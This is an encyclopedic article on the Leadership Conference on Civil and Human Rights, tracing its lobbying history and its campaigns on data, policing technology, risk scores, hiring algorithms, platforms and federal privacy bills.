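# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its Center for Civil Rights and Technology

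## The coalition, its methods and its first data principles, 1950 to 2014

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of American advocacy groups, with offices in Washington, that lobbies Congress and federal agencies on civil rights. It has more than 240 national member organizations, according to its *About Us* page, ranging from the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to labor unions, religious bodies and disability groups. For most of its history it worked on segregation, voting, jobs, housing and judges. Since 2014 it has also argued that companies and agencies that use computers to sort people must comply with civil rights law, and since 2023 it has done so through its Center for Civil Rights and Technology.

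### Founding and the laws of the 1960s

A. Philip Randolph, Roy Wilkins and Arnold Aronson founded the coalition in 1950 as the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights. Randolph headed the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a union of mostly Black railway workers. Wilkins came from the NAACP, and Aronson from an umbrella body of Jewish organizations. President Truman's civil rights committee had set out a program of federal action in 1947, and according to the NAACP's *Recommitment to Leadership Conference on Civil Rights*, the coalition was formed to carry it out.

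In January 1950 more than 4,000 delegates came to Washington for three days of lobbying, but every bill they wanted died in the Senate. According to the Leadership Conference's *At 75 Our Work Continues*, the organizers thought they had too much momentum to stop, so they merged the mobilization with a council that Randolph led for a permanent fair employment commission. For 13 years the resulting Leadership Conference amounted to a desk drawer and a file cabinet in Aronson's New York office.

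That changed in 1963, when President Kennedy sent Congress a civil rights bill and the coalition opened a Washington office to strengthen it and get it passed. Hundreds of volunteers took turns in the House gallery, noting who was present and how each member voted on amendments. About a dozen others, known as O'Grady's Raiders after the union lobbyist Jane O'Grady, ran through the office buildings to fetch friendly members when a vote came up. In the Senate, where the lack of a quorum could stall the bill, the coalition printed a "Quorum Boxscore" of absentees so that voters could complain to them. On June 10, 1964, the Senate voted for the first time to limit debate on a civil rights bill.

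The Leadership Conference's *Strength in Coalition* says the coalition "lobbied for and won" five laws: three Civil Rights Acts (1957, 1960 and 1964), the 1965 Voting Rights Act and the 1968 Fair Housing Act. The Library of Congress' *Leadership Conference on Civil Rights records, 1922-1991* describes only efforts to lobby for such laws and monitor their enforcement. The evidence of the coalition's influence is strongest for the 1964 act, because its methods are on record and Martin Luther King Jr. telegraphed the coalition that House passage was a tribute to its work. The 1964 and 1968 acts matter most for what came later. The 1964 act bans discrimination in employment and in programs that receive federal money, the 1968 act bans it in housing, and neither has an exception for decisions that an employer or landlord leaves to a machine.

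### Members, money and methods

After the laws passed, they still had to be enforced, so the coalition set up a committee on compliance. It also began publishing the voting records of members of Congress, and in 1969 it created a sister organization for research and public education, now the Leadership Conference Education Fund. In 2010 the coalition added "human rights" to its name.

The two bodies exist because of tax law. The Leadership Conference is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, so it may lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. Donors can deduct gifts to the Education Fund, a 501(c)(3) charity that may do only limited lobbying. The two share one staff. The Leadership Conference had no employees of its own in 2024 and paid the Education Fund $2.66 million that year for its share of people and offices, according to Civic Intelligence's *The Leadership Conference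 on CIVIL and Human Rights Inc*, a copy of its tax filing. Representatives of the member organizations meet once a year and elect the board's officers. The board, which had 31 directors in 2024, governs between meetings. Judith Lichtman, a veteran women's rights lawyer, chaired it that year. The vice chairs included the heads of the NAACP and of the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and the president of a large public employees' union was treasurer.

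The Education Fund, the charitable arm, receives most of the money. It took in $13.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Leadership Conference Education Fund Inc*, against $2.3 million for the lobbying body. Its income was $7.6 million in 2014, the year of the first data principles, and peaked at $46.6 million in 2020. From 2022 to 2024 the Education Fund spent $22.3 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $62.7 million to $41.0 million. Contributions made up 85 percent of its 2024 revenue. Neither body has to publish its donors' names, so the main funders are hard to identify. One publicly recorded grant is $200,000 from a Heising-Simons philanthropy to the lobbying body, listed in Cause IQ's database in November 2024.

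The coalition's everyday tools take fewer resources than the 1964 campaign did. A sign-on letter is a letter to officials or companies that one organization drafts and others choose whether to sign, so the list of signatories gives a rough measure of agreement. Agency comments are written submissions on rules that a federal agency proposes. A scored vote is a vote in Congress that the coalition announces it will count in its published ratings of members, which pressures them to vote its way. The ratings grew out of the voting records of the 1960s, and the Leadership Conference released the latest, for the 119th Congress, on October 13, 2026.

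Wade Henderson, who had run the NAACP's Washington bureau, became president in 1996 and led the coalition for about two decades. Vanita Gupta, who had recently headed the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, succeeded him in 2017. Gupta left in January 2021 when she was nominated as associate attorney general, and Henderson returned as interim president until spring 2022. Maya Wiley, a civil rights lawyer and former counsel to the mayor of New York, took over in May 2022, according to the dates in ProPublica's *Leadership Conference On Civil And Human Rights Inc*.

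### From telephones to data

The coalition first worked on technology through its Media and Telecommunications Task Force, a group of member organizations that dealt mainly with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting and telephones. To make broadband more affordable, the task force wanted Lifeline, a federal subsidy for poor households' telephone service, to cover internet access as well, and the FCC made that change in 2016. The task force also opposed letting companies buy more local media outlets before the FCC had studied how mergers affected ownership by women and people of color.

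The third issue was the cost of calling a relative in prison. Phone companies held exclusive contracts with prisons and jails, and families paid whatever the contracts allowed. Civil rights groups, including the Leadership Conference, pressed the FCC for limits, and in August 2013 the agency capped interstate collect calls at 25 cents a minute and prepaid ones at 21 cents. These fights, none of which involved an algorithm, gave the coalition practice in arguing that a price or business rule can fall mostly on one race even if it doesn't mention race. They also brought the coalition allies. At least five of the 14 groups that signed the 2014 data principles worked mainly on media or telecommunications.

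### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It depends on the reason for the decision, so an employer who instructs a program to mark down women is liable on this theory. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

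A disparate impact case over hiring goes in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

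In an invented example, an employer buys a screening tool that scores applicants partly on how far they live from the office. It passes 48 of 80 white applicants (60 percent) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30 percent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.5. Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for checking hiring tests, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach at least 0.8, the tool would have had to pass 20 Black applicants, eight more than it did.

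The guideline is a rule of thumb that helps enforcement agencies decide where to look. People often mistake it for the legal test, but it bears only on the first step. It also ignores the number of applicants. In the example, the gap is about 3.1 standard deviations from what equal pass rates would produce, and courts have tended to treat two or three as enough to rule out chance. If the tool had passed 6 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be only about 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60 and 54 percent, the ratio is 0.9, which easily satisfies the guideline, even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

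Even a convincing disparity doesn't settle the case. The employer might show that people with short commutes stay longer in the job and that turnover is very expensive. The applicant might answer that, without the distance score, the tool predicts just as well and passes 21 of the 40. Most of the expense of such a lawsuit comes from arguing over justification and alternatives, and an applicant who cannot find out what the tool measures has little evidence to offer.

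The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue over disparate impact alone under the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programs, which leaves those cases to the government. The Trump administration has opposed disparate impact theory as a whole since 2025.

### The 2014 principles

On January 17, 2014, in a speech about surveillance reform, President Obama gave his counselor John Podesta 90 days to review "big data", the then-common term for collecting and analyzing very large sets of records. Fourteen organizations answered on February 27 with a one-page statement. According to the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil rights groups had never before spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for communities of color and women. The five aims in the Leadership Conference's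 *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* were these:

- Stop high-tech profiling, with clear limits on surveillance tools and audits of their use.
- Ensure fairness in automated decisions about jobs, health, education and lending.
- Preserve constitutional principles, search warrants above all, when the government holds the data.
- Give individuals more control over what companies collect about them, and require a judge's involvement before non-public information goes to the government.
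- Protect people from inaccurate data by letting them see and correct the records behind important decisions.

The signatories were the ACLU, Asian Americans Advancing Justice — AAJC, the Center for Media Justice, ColorOfChange, Common Cause, Free Press, the Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the National Council of La Raza, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, the National Urban League, the NOW Foundation, New America's Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge.

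The aim on automated decisions is the one that shaped the coalition's later work. The signatories wanted automated decision-making "judged by its impact on real people", which is disparate impact in plain English. They also warned that systems blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them. That warning answers the most common defense of a scoring program, that it was not given anyone's race. The tool in the example above was not given race either. The signatories were much more tentative about remedies, saying only that independent review "may be necessary".

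Podesta's group took up the concern in *Big Data*, which the Executive Office of the President published in May 2014. *Big Data* cited the principles in a footnote to a passage on "redlining", banks' old practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods, and the fear that algorithms would revive it. It also made discrimination one of its main findings. A footnote proves little about influence, but the groups also took part in the discussions. PBS reported that discrimination had come up unexpectedly during the review, and that civil rights leaders had told the White House about employers who mapped where applicants lived and rated them by location. Chris Calabrese of the ACLU told techPresident that the mere acknowledgment was huge.

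Podesta's group then made modest policy recommendations. It recommended that the Justice Department, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and two consumer protection agencies acquire the technical expertise to spot a "discriminatory impact on protected classes" and plan how to investigate it. None of its six main recommendations would have required a company to test its own system or open it to outside review.

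Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, thought even this went too far. In *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, New (2016) complained that the 2014 review rested almost entirely on hypothetical harms. He had a point about its best-known example, a Boston app that used drivers' smartphones to find potholes. The app might have steered repairs to richer districts, but the city spotted the problem before launch. The review also included measurements from a 2009 evaluation of the federal E-Verify system, which at first check wrongly failed to confirm the right to work of 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens. But it had no documented case of an employer or lender discriminating through an algorithm.

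A White House progress report in February 2015 credited the principles with informing the review, according to the Leadership Conference's *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015). The progress report also mentioned a conference on data and civil rights that the coalition had co-hosted the previous October. A second full report, in May 2016, presented case studies in credit, hiring, higher education and criminal justice. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016), Henderson welcomed the report and asked federal agencies to do more.

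### The 2020 revision

On October 21, 2020, the coalition and its allies issued a new version with six principles, which Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) prints in full. Twelve of the original 14 signatories signed again, some under new names, and 14 others joined, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn, which had their own technical staff. One added principle is that technology should actively improve the lives of people who have faced discrimination, not merely avoid harming them. Another is transparency and accountability, including a fair appeals process for any technology with serious consequences for people's lives.

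The larger change is that in 2014 the groups had wanted limits and audits so that any surveillance tools would be used responsibly, but in 2020 they wrote that some surveillance technologies "should simply never be deployed". They added that in many high-stakes decisions the best outcome is to use no automated tool at all. They also called for new legal protections and extended the principle on automated decisions to housing, immigration and the criminal legal system. The demand on inaccurate data got weaker. The 2014 principle included an explicit right to see and correct one's own record. The 2020 text has no direct successor to it, though it calls for people to be told what data an organization collects and how it uses them.

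## Demands on police, courts, employers and platforms from 2015

The coalition spent five years working on particular products before it in 2020 publicly opposed any use of some surveillance tools. It usually worked with Upturn, a Washington group whose staff knew both the law and the software.

### Body cameras

Police departments rushed to buy body cameras after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Civil rights groups wanted cameras to hold officers accountable, but they do this poorly if officers choose when to record and departments can withhold the footage. Cameras with facial recognition can also be used to track passersby. In May 2015 the groups published principles for camera programs, which 34 organizations endorsed, according to Upturn's *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2017).

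The coalition and Upturn then used the principles to grade departments. In The Leadership Conference and Upturn's *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2015), they scored 25 departments on eight criteria: whether the department

- publishes its camera policy
- limits officers' discretion over when to record
- protects the privacy of people on film
- makes officers write their reports before they watch the footage
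- deletes footage it doesn't need
- guards against tampering and misuse
- lets people who file complaints see the footage
- limits facial recognition and other biometric searches.

The 2016 edition covered about 50 departments. None fully met all eight criteria, only 13 met more than two, and Ferguson and Fresno met none, according to the Washington Examiner's *Civil rights group* (2016). The 2017 edition covered 75 departments. Only four expressly let people who file misconduct complaints see all relevant footage, and only seven put any limit on facial recognition, according to The Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs*. Of the departments graded the year before, 26 had the same marks, 18 had improved slightly and seven had got worse.

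The sharpest dispute was over whether officers should watch the video before writing their reports. In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, had advised departments to allow this because it believed reports would be more accurate. The coalition and Upturn wanted officers to write a report from memory first, then watch the video and file a supplement, so that investigators would have two independent pieces of evidence. No department in the 2017 edition always required officers to do this.

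Others doubted that one standard could suit every city. *Key Trends in BWC Policy and Practice* (2017), an analysis on the Justice Department's website, favored policies that respond to local circumstances. The scorecard also graded only written rules, so a department with excellent rules that its officers ignored would have scored well.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. On August 31, 2016, the Leadership Conference and 16 other organizations, in *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), objected that those records mostly document what police respond to and come across. Upturn's *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now* confirms that its staff helped with the drafting. The danger is a feedback loop, which an invented example makes easier to follow:

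1. Two neighborhoods have equal amounts of street crime, but the police send six of their ten patrol cars to neighborhood A and four to B.
2. Each car finds five offenses a month, so the records show 30 offenses in A and 20 in B.
3. The software ranks A as the riskier place, and the department moves a car there from B.
4. With seven cars in A and three in B, the records show 35 offenses and 15. The forecast looks correct, so the department moves another car, and the next month's records show 40 and 10.

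If the department instead divided its cars in proportion to the records, the split would stay at six to four. It would never even out, because nobody counts the offenses that the police don't see.

The signatories wanted vendors to disclose their data and methods, and independent experts to assess each system before large-scale use. They also wanted public audits of each system's effects by race and neighborhood. They wrote that a computer's judgment is never an additional reason to stop or search anyone. But they suggested that departments use forecasting to find officers at risk of misconduct.

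PredPol, a leading vendor, replied that its software relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and left out drug offenses. This breaks the loop at the second step, at least partly, since a burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. But the problem remains, because people in some neighborhoods call the police more readily than in others. A randomized trial in Los Angeles, which researchers including PredPol's founders published in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts. This is decent evidence that the software was no worse than the existing practice, which the signatories also considered biased.

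Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing budget constraints, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing that June. Local campaigners had fought both programs, so it is hard to say how much the national statement contributed.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns likely matches. The coalition has opposed its use since 2016, according to *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* (2024). Bagchi, then the Center's vice president, described the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit in February 2023. Police held her for 11 hours after a false match, when she was eight months pregnant. She was the seventh person known to have been wrongfully arrested this way, and all seven were Black.

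Seven cases can't establish an error rate, and human mistakes usually contributed. In one of the other Detroit cases Bagchi listed, the victim had also picked out the wrong man. Better evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, though the most accurate showed much smaller gaps. Advocates often cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial software guessed the wrong gender for up to one in three Black women, but guessing gender is a different task from matching faces.

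The Leadership Conference and more than 40 other groups asked President Biden to halt federal use of facial recognition in the *Coalition letter requesting federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition technology* (2021). They wanted the halt to last until the bias was gone and Congress had authorized specific uses with safeguards. They also asked him to stop states and cities from buying the technology with federal money. They argued that the technology was inaccurate and biased, and that even a perfect system would let the government follow everyone in public. Since accuracy has improved, the coalition's case now depends more on the second argument.

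In *Tech and Police Groups Urge Lawmakers Not to Ban Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and its allies, 39 groups in all, told Congress that bans would deprive officers of an important tool. They preferred guidance, training and better testing. Bagchi's testimony left some room for this approach. It mainly argued that agencies should not use facial recognition, but it also listed the safeguards they would need if they did, including independent evaluation and a remedy for people harmed.

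The federal moratorium bill of 2021 never became law, but at least 15 cities had banned government use of facial recognition by February 2021. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit that the ACLU had brought for Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. The city agreed not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone.

Federal use has since grown. Immigration officers now use the technology to identify people and check citizenship, and they keep the data for 15 years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026). In February, EPIC endorsed a bill to ban this. The same month, the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee* (2026) asked senators to rein in surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. By 2025 the department had identified 238 uses of AI, more than half of them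 in its two main immigration enforcement agencies, according to a report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

### Risk scores in court

After an arrest, a judge often has only a few minutes to decide whether to release the person, demand cash bail or order detention. Pretrial risk assessment tools estimate the chance that the person will miss court or be arrested again. Many reformers hoped these tools would replace cash bail.

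The best-known tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists its nine factors: age, whether the current offense is violent, any pending charge, three kinds of past conviction, recent missed court dates, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. Software adds up points for these factors and converts them to two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence.

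On the PSA's new-arrest scale, a 21-year-old with one misdemeanor conviction, one recent missed court date and a charge still pending from an earlier arrest would score 5. The published weights give two points for age, one for the conviction, one for the missed date and three for the pending charge, for a total of seven. Without the pending charge, which no court has yet tested, the total would be four and the score 3. Race isn't an input, but if police make more arrests in Black neighborhoods, residents will have more pending charges and convictions. They will also face more new arrests, which is the outcome the tool predicts.

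For this reason more than 100 organizations published a joint statement in July 2018, which the Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* introduced. They wanted courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using such tools at all. For places that used them anyway, they set six principles:

1. The tool must reduce, and ultimately eliminate, unwarranted racial disparities.
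2. It must never recommend detention. If it doesn't recommend immediate release, it must recommend a hearing.
3. Courts may detain or supervise people only after an individual hearing at which the defense can contest the evidence.
4. The tool must express its result as a likelihood of success on release, in clear and concrete terms.
5. The community must have a say in its design and oversight, and independent experts must regularly revalidate it.
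6. Its design must be public, and defense lawyers must be able to challenge it.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied the next day. It agreed about transparency, community input and independent validation, but said the coalition had misunderstood the tools' role, since judges can ignore them. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argued that the tools should be compared with a hurried judge who has no score, that statistical predictions are generally more accurate than unaided human ones, and that several studies had found less detention where judges used the tools. They also pointed out that a score based on racially biased data could still produce less disparity than judges do alone.

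Later studies give the tools' defenders weaker support. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that pretrial detention in a large Texas county fell 8.5 percent when scores were introduced, but the effect disappeared within two months. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave a judge the PSA in randomly selected cases. The score did not make bail decisions more accurate. Following the PSA's advice alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

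In Utah, the PSA's recommendations were more lenient than judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in four counties, where the PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who did not see the score released 20 percent of those people without cash bail, compared with 28 percent for judges who saw it. The score therefore led to more releases, though judges still rejected most of its recommendations to release. The PSA scores people the same way everywhere, but jurisdictions have different judges and different formulas for turning scores into recommendations, so any general claim that these tools raise or lower detention is hard to defend.

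The evidence on race is also mixed. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, an analysis of more than 650,000 federal cases, found that disparities fell 75 percent from 2004 to 2024, with a lasting drop after a risk tool came into full use in 2011. The study had no randomized comparison, so other reforms might explain some of the change. The decline is still some evidence against the prediction that risk scores would make disparities worse.

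The coalition's view gained political support. The Pretrial Justice Institute, once a leading advocate of the tools, withdrew its support in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessments, but this kept money bail, which the coalition also opposed. Imai and colleagues note that dozens of jurisdictions still give judges the PSA.

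### Hiring tests and housing algorithms

Employers were screening applicants with online games, personality tests and software that scored recorded interviews. In July 2020 the Leadership Conference, Upturn and other groups published civil rights principles for these tools. The groups wanted employers to avoid tools that discriminate, measure only what a job requires, tell applicants how an assessment works, and have independent auditors check it before and after adoption. They also wanted regulators to oversee the vendors.

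Vendors reply that people are biased too. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more calls from employers than similar ones with Black-sounding names. A standard test at least applies the same rule to everyone. But it also repeats any flaw with every applicant, and without an audit, the applicant and the employer may both miss it.

The principles were not binding. A 2021 New York City law requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, but only for sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not require employers to check for harm to disabled or older applicants. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, was still urging employers in September 2026 to test tools on their own data and monitor the results. In an essay for *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), which the Center published,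 she warned that vendors are unlikely to reveal many details.

In housing the coalition was defending an existing right. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to make disparate impact claims (over unjustified harm from neutral rules) much harder to bring. HUD said that it was following a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which had upheld such claims in housing but insisted on a strong causal link between policy and disparity. The proposal included three special defenses for landlords, lenders and insurers that used an algorithm. A defendant could defeat a claim by showing any one of these:

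- None of the model's main inputs was a close substitute for race or another protected characteristic, and the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk.
- A recognized outside company that sets industry standards had made the model, and the defendant used it as intended.
- A neutral expert had validated the model and found no such substitutes among its inputs.

Suppose a landlord buys a tenant screening score from a big vendor, and the score rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones. Under the second defense, the landlord could win without justifying the score. HUD said the applicant should sue the vendor, which controls the model. The coalition and its allies objected that applicants often can't find out who built a model or what is in it. They also objected to testing inputs one at a time, since several facts that seem unrelated to race can together reveal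 a person's race fairly well.

HUD dropped the three defenses from the final rule in September 2020, but kept the higher barriers to suing and added another defense for predictive models. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect, and HUD restored its 2013 standard in 2023. That was a win for the coalition's side, but the Trump administration turned against disparate impact in 2025.

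### Platforms and elections

The coalition had little law to rely on with social media companies. In 2016 ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing ads from Black users, and civil rights groups were also complaining about threats and voter suppression on the site. The Leadership Conference joined Color of Change, Muslim Advocates and others in pressing for an outside review. Facebook agreed in May 2018 and chose Laura Murphy, a former head of the ACLU's Washington office, to lead it.

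The audit ran for two years. Murphy's team credited Facebook with banning white nationalist content and widening its rules against voter suppression. The company had also agreed, in a settlement with civil rights groups, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code. But in the final report, in July 2020, the auditors called some recent decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The main examples were Facebook's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump that, in the auditors' view, made false claims about mail voting and encouraged violence against protesters. Vanita Gupta and two other civil rights leaders had argued with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, about those posts a month earlier without changing his mind. Facebook did accept a recommendation to appoint a senior civil rights executive.

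Generative AI then made it easy to fake a candidate's voice or face. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. That June, the coalition sent technology companies a letter demanding that they protect voters against disinformation. It also produced an online guide in English and Spanish to help voters recognize disinformation. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* lists both the letter and the guide.

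In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would end professional fact-checking in the United States, rely on "community notes" written by users, and loosen its rules on speech about immigration and gender. He said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that moderation had led to too much censorship. The company was making millions of removals a day and estimated that one or two of every ten may have been mistakes, which would amount to a great deal of lawful speech.

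More than 16,000 people signed a petition the coalition started, and Maya Wiley again demanded that Meta restore fact-checking. In the Leadership Conference's *Industry Accountability*, the Center cited a projection that users could encounter at least 277 million more harmful posts a year. The Center's more concrete examples were threats against Springfield, Ohio, after false stories about immigrants there, and against aid workers after two hurricanes in 2024.

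Wiley answered the free speech objection on January 20, 2026, in the Leadership Conference's *An Open Letter to Tech Companies*. Wiley wrote that platforms, as private companies, have "a legal right and a responsibility" to decide what they publish. The claim about a legal right is correct, since the First Amendment restrains the government, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its main feed as protected expression. But the same right protects Meta's choice to stop checking facts, and it doesn't help users whose lawful posts are wrongly removed. For those users, Wiley asked companies to give a specific reason whenever they moderate a post and to have human employees oversee the process.

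With no legal means of forcing the companies to act, Wiley appealed to their interests, warning that users and advertisers would leave platforms full of abuse and lies. Meta's advertising revenue grew strongly in 2025, so the warning probably did little to persuade it. Wiley also asked companies not to give any administration data or technology that it could use against the coalition's communities, especially for immigration enforcement.

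On June 17, 2026, the Leadership Conference signed *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), a more specific letter on AI and the midterm elections from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and 23 other organizations. To counter deepfakes, the signatories asked AI companies to put durable watermarks or other records of origin into what their tools produce, and asked platforms to read those records and label the content. They also asked platforms to bring back professional fact-checkers and to publish reports on election problems before and after the vote.

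The signatories were stricter about chatbots, which they said should not answer questions about when, where or how to vote and should instead send people to election offices or a nonpartisan hotline. This would prevent some wrong answers but would also withhold many correct ones. The signatories also asked companies to renew a 2024 accord in which 27 of them had made eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections, though they conceded that the companies had kept those commitments unevenly.

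## Federal bills, a technology center and a guide for companies, 2022 to May 2025

Companies that changed their products under pressure from the coalition could change them back, as Meta did with fact-checking. A federal law would be harder to undo, and in 2022 Congress looked ready to pass a general privacy law. The coalition wanted that law to prohibit discrimination as well.

### The privacy bill of 2022

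In May 2022 the Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, with 57 organizations, asked congressional leaders for such a law in *Support a Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law that Safeguards Civil Rights Online* (2022). In June the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA).

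Section 207 of the 2022 U.S. House committee text would have forbidden companies to use personal data in a way that discriminates by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, or that "otherwise makes unavailable" the equal enjoyment of goods or services on any of those grounds. It exempted private clubs, companies testing themselves for discrimination, and efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers.

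Section 207 would have applied to businesses that older laws miss. Suppose an online furniture store offers discounts by zip code, and Black customers rarely get them. The 1964 Civil Rights Act's rules on public accommodations cover hotels, restaurants and theaters but not ordinary shops. A law from 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, but a customer has to prove that the store intended to discriminate. Under section 207, customers could have argued that the store's use of their location data denied them equal enjoyment of its goods.

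The customers might still have lost, because the ban didn't explicitly cover disparate impact. They would have had a decent argument, since the words "otherwise makes unavailable" echo the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court relied on that act's similar wording in its 2015 housing decision. But the term "disparate impact" appeared only in a separate list of harms that companies had to assess, and the store's lawyers would surely have pointed that out.

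Under the other half of section 207, the largest data companies would have had to assess their riskier algorithms every year and describe the training data, the outputs and the steps they had taken against disparate impact. Developers of algorithms for important decisions would have had to evaluate them before deployment. Companies would have had to send both documents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, but could have chosen whether to publish even a summary. They could also have carried out the assessments and evaluations themselves. In its *Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2022), the Leadership Conference called the bill the best opportunity for a strong law but still asked for independent auditors.

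The committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill was novel because it compromised on two old disputes. It would have let harmed people sue without waiting for a government agency (a private right of action), but only from two years after enactment. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws (preemption). The coalition evidently found this compromise acceptable, and argued in its letter that the bill went beyond existing state privacy laws, including California's.

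Others rejected the trade. California's attorney general and nine other attorneys general objected that the bill would cap privacy rights when it should set a minimum. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said it had "major enforcement holes". In August, 48 organizations urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a vote (*Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022, EPIC's copy). Pelosi, a Californian, had doubts about overriding her state's law and never scheduled one. The bill died when that Congress ended.

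### Turning against the 2024 version

In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, by then the House committee's chair, released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Their first draft kept the ban on discrimination and strengthened the assessments. According to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*, it required independent third parties to conduct them, as the coalition had wanted in 2022. It also let people opt out of having an algorithm make important decisions about them.

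The draft of June 20 dropped all of this, cutting 13 of the bill's 174 pages. Five days later 56 organizations, led by the coalition, the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU, asked the committee to postpone its markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) argued that unfair decisions about mortgages, school places and jobs had overtaken leaks and targeted ads as the worst abuses of data, and that a privacy law that ignored such decisions would miss the main problem. The Lawyers' Committee added that the weakened bill would still preempt state laws, some of which were now stronger than the bill.

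Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told The Record that the provisions had probably been cut in "horse trading", and that adding too much to a bill can delay or derail it. This is reasonable, since a narrower privacy law might have been better than none. But the cuts did not win over the people blocking the bill.

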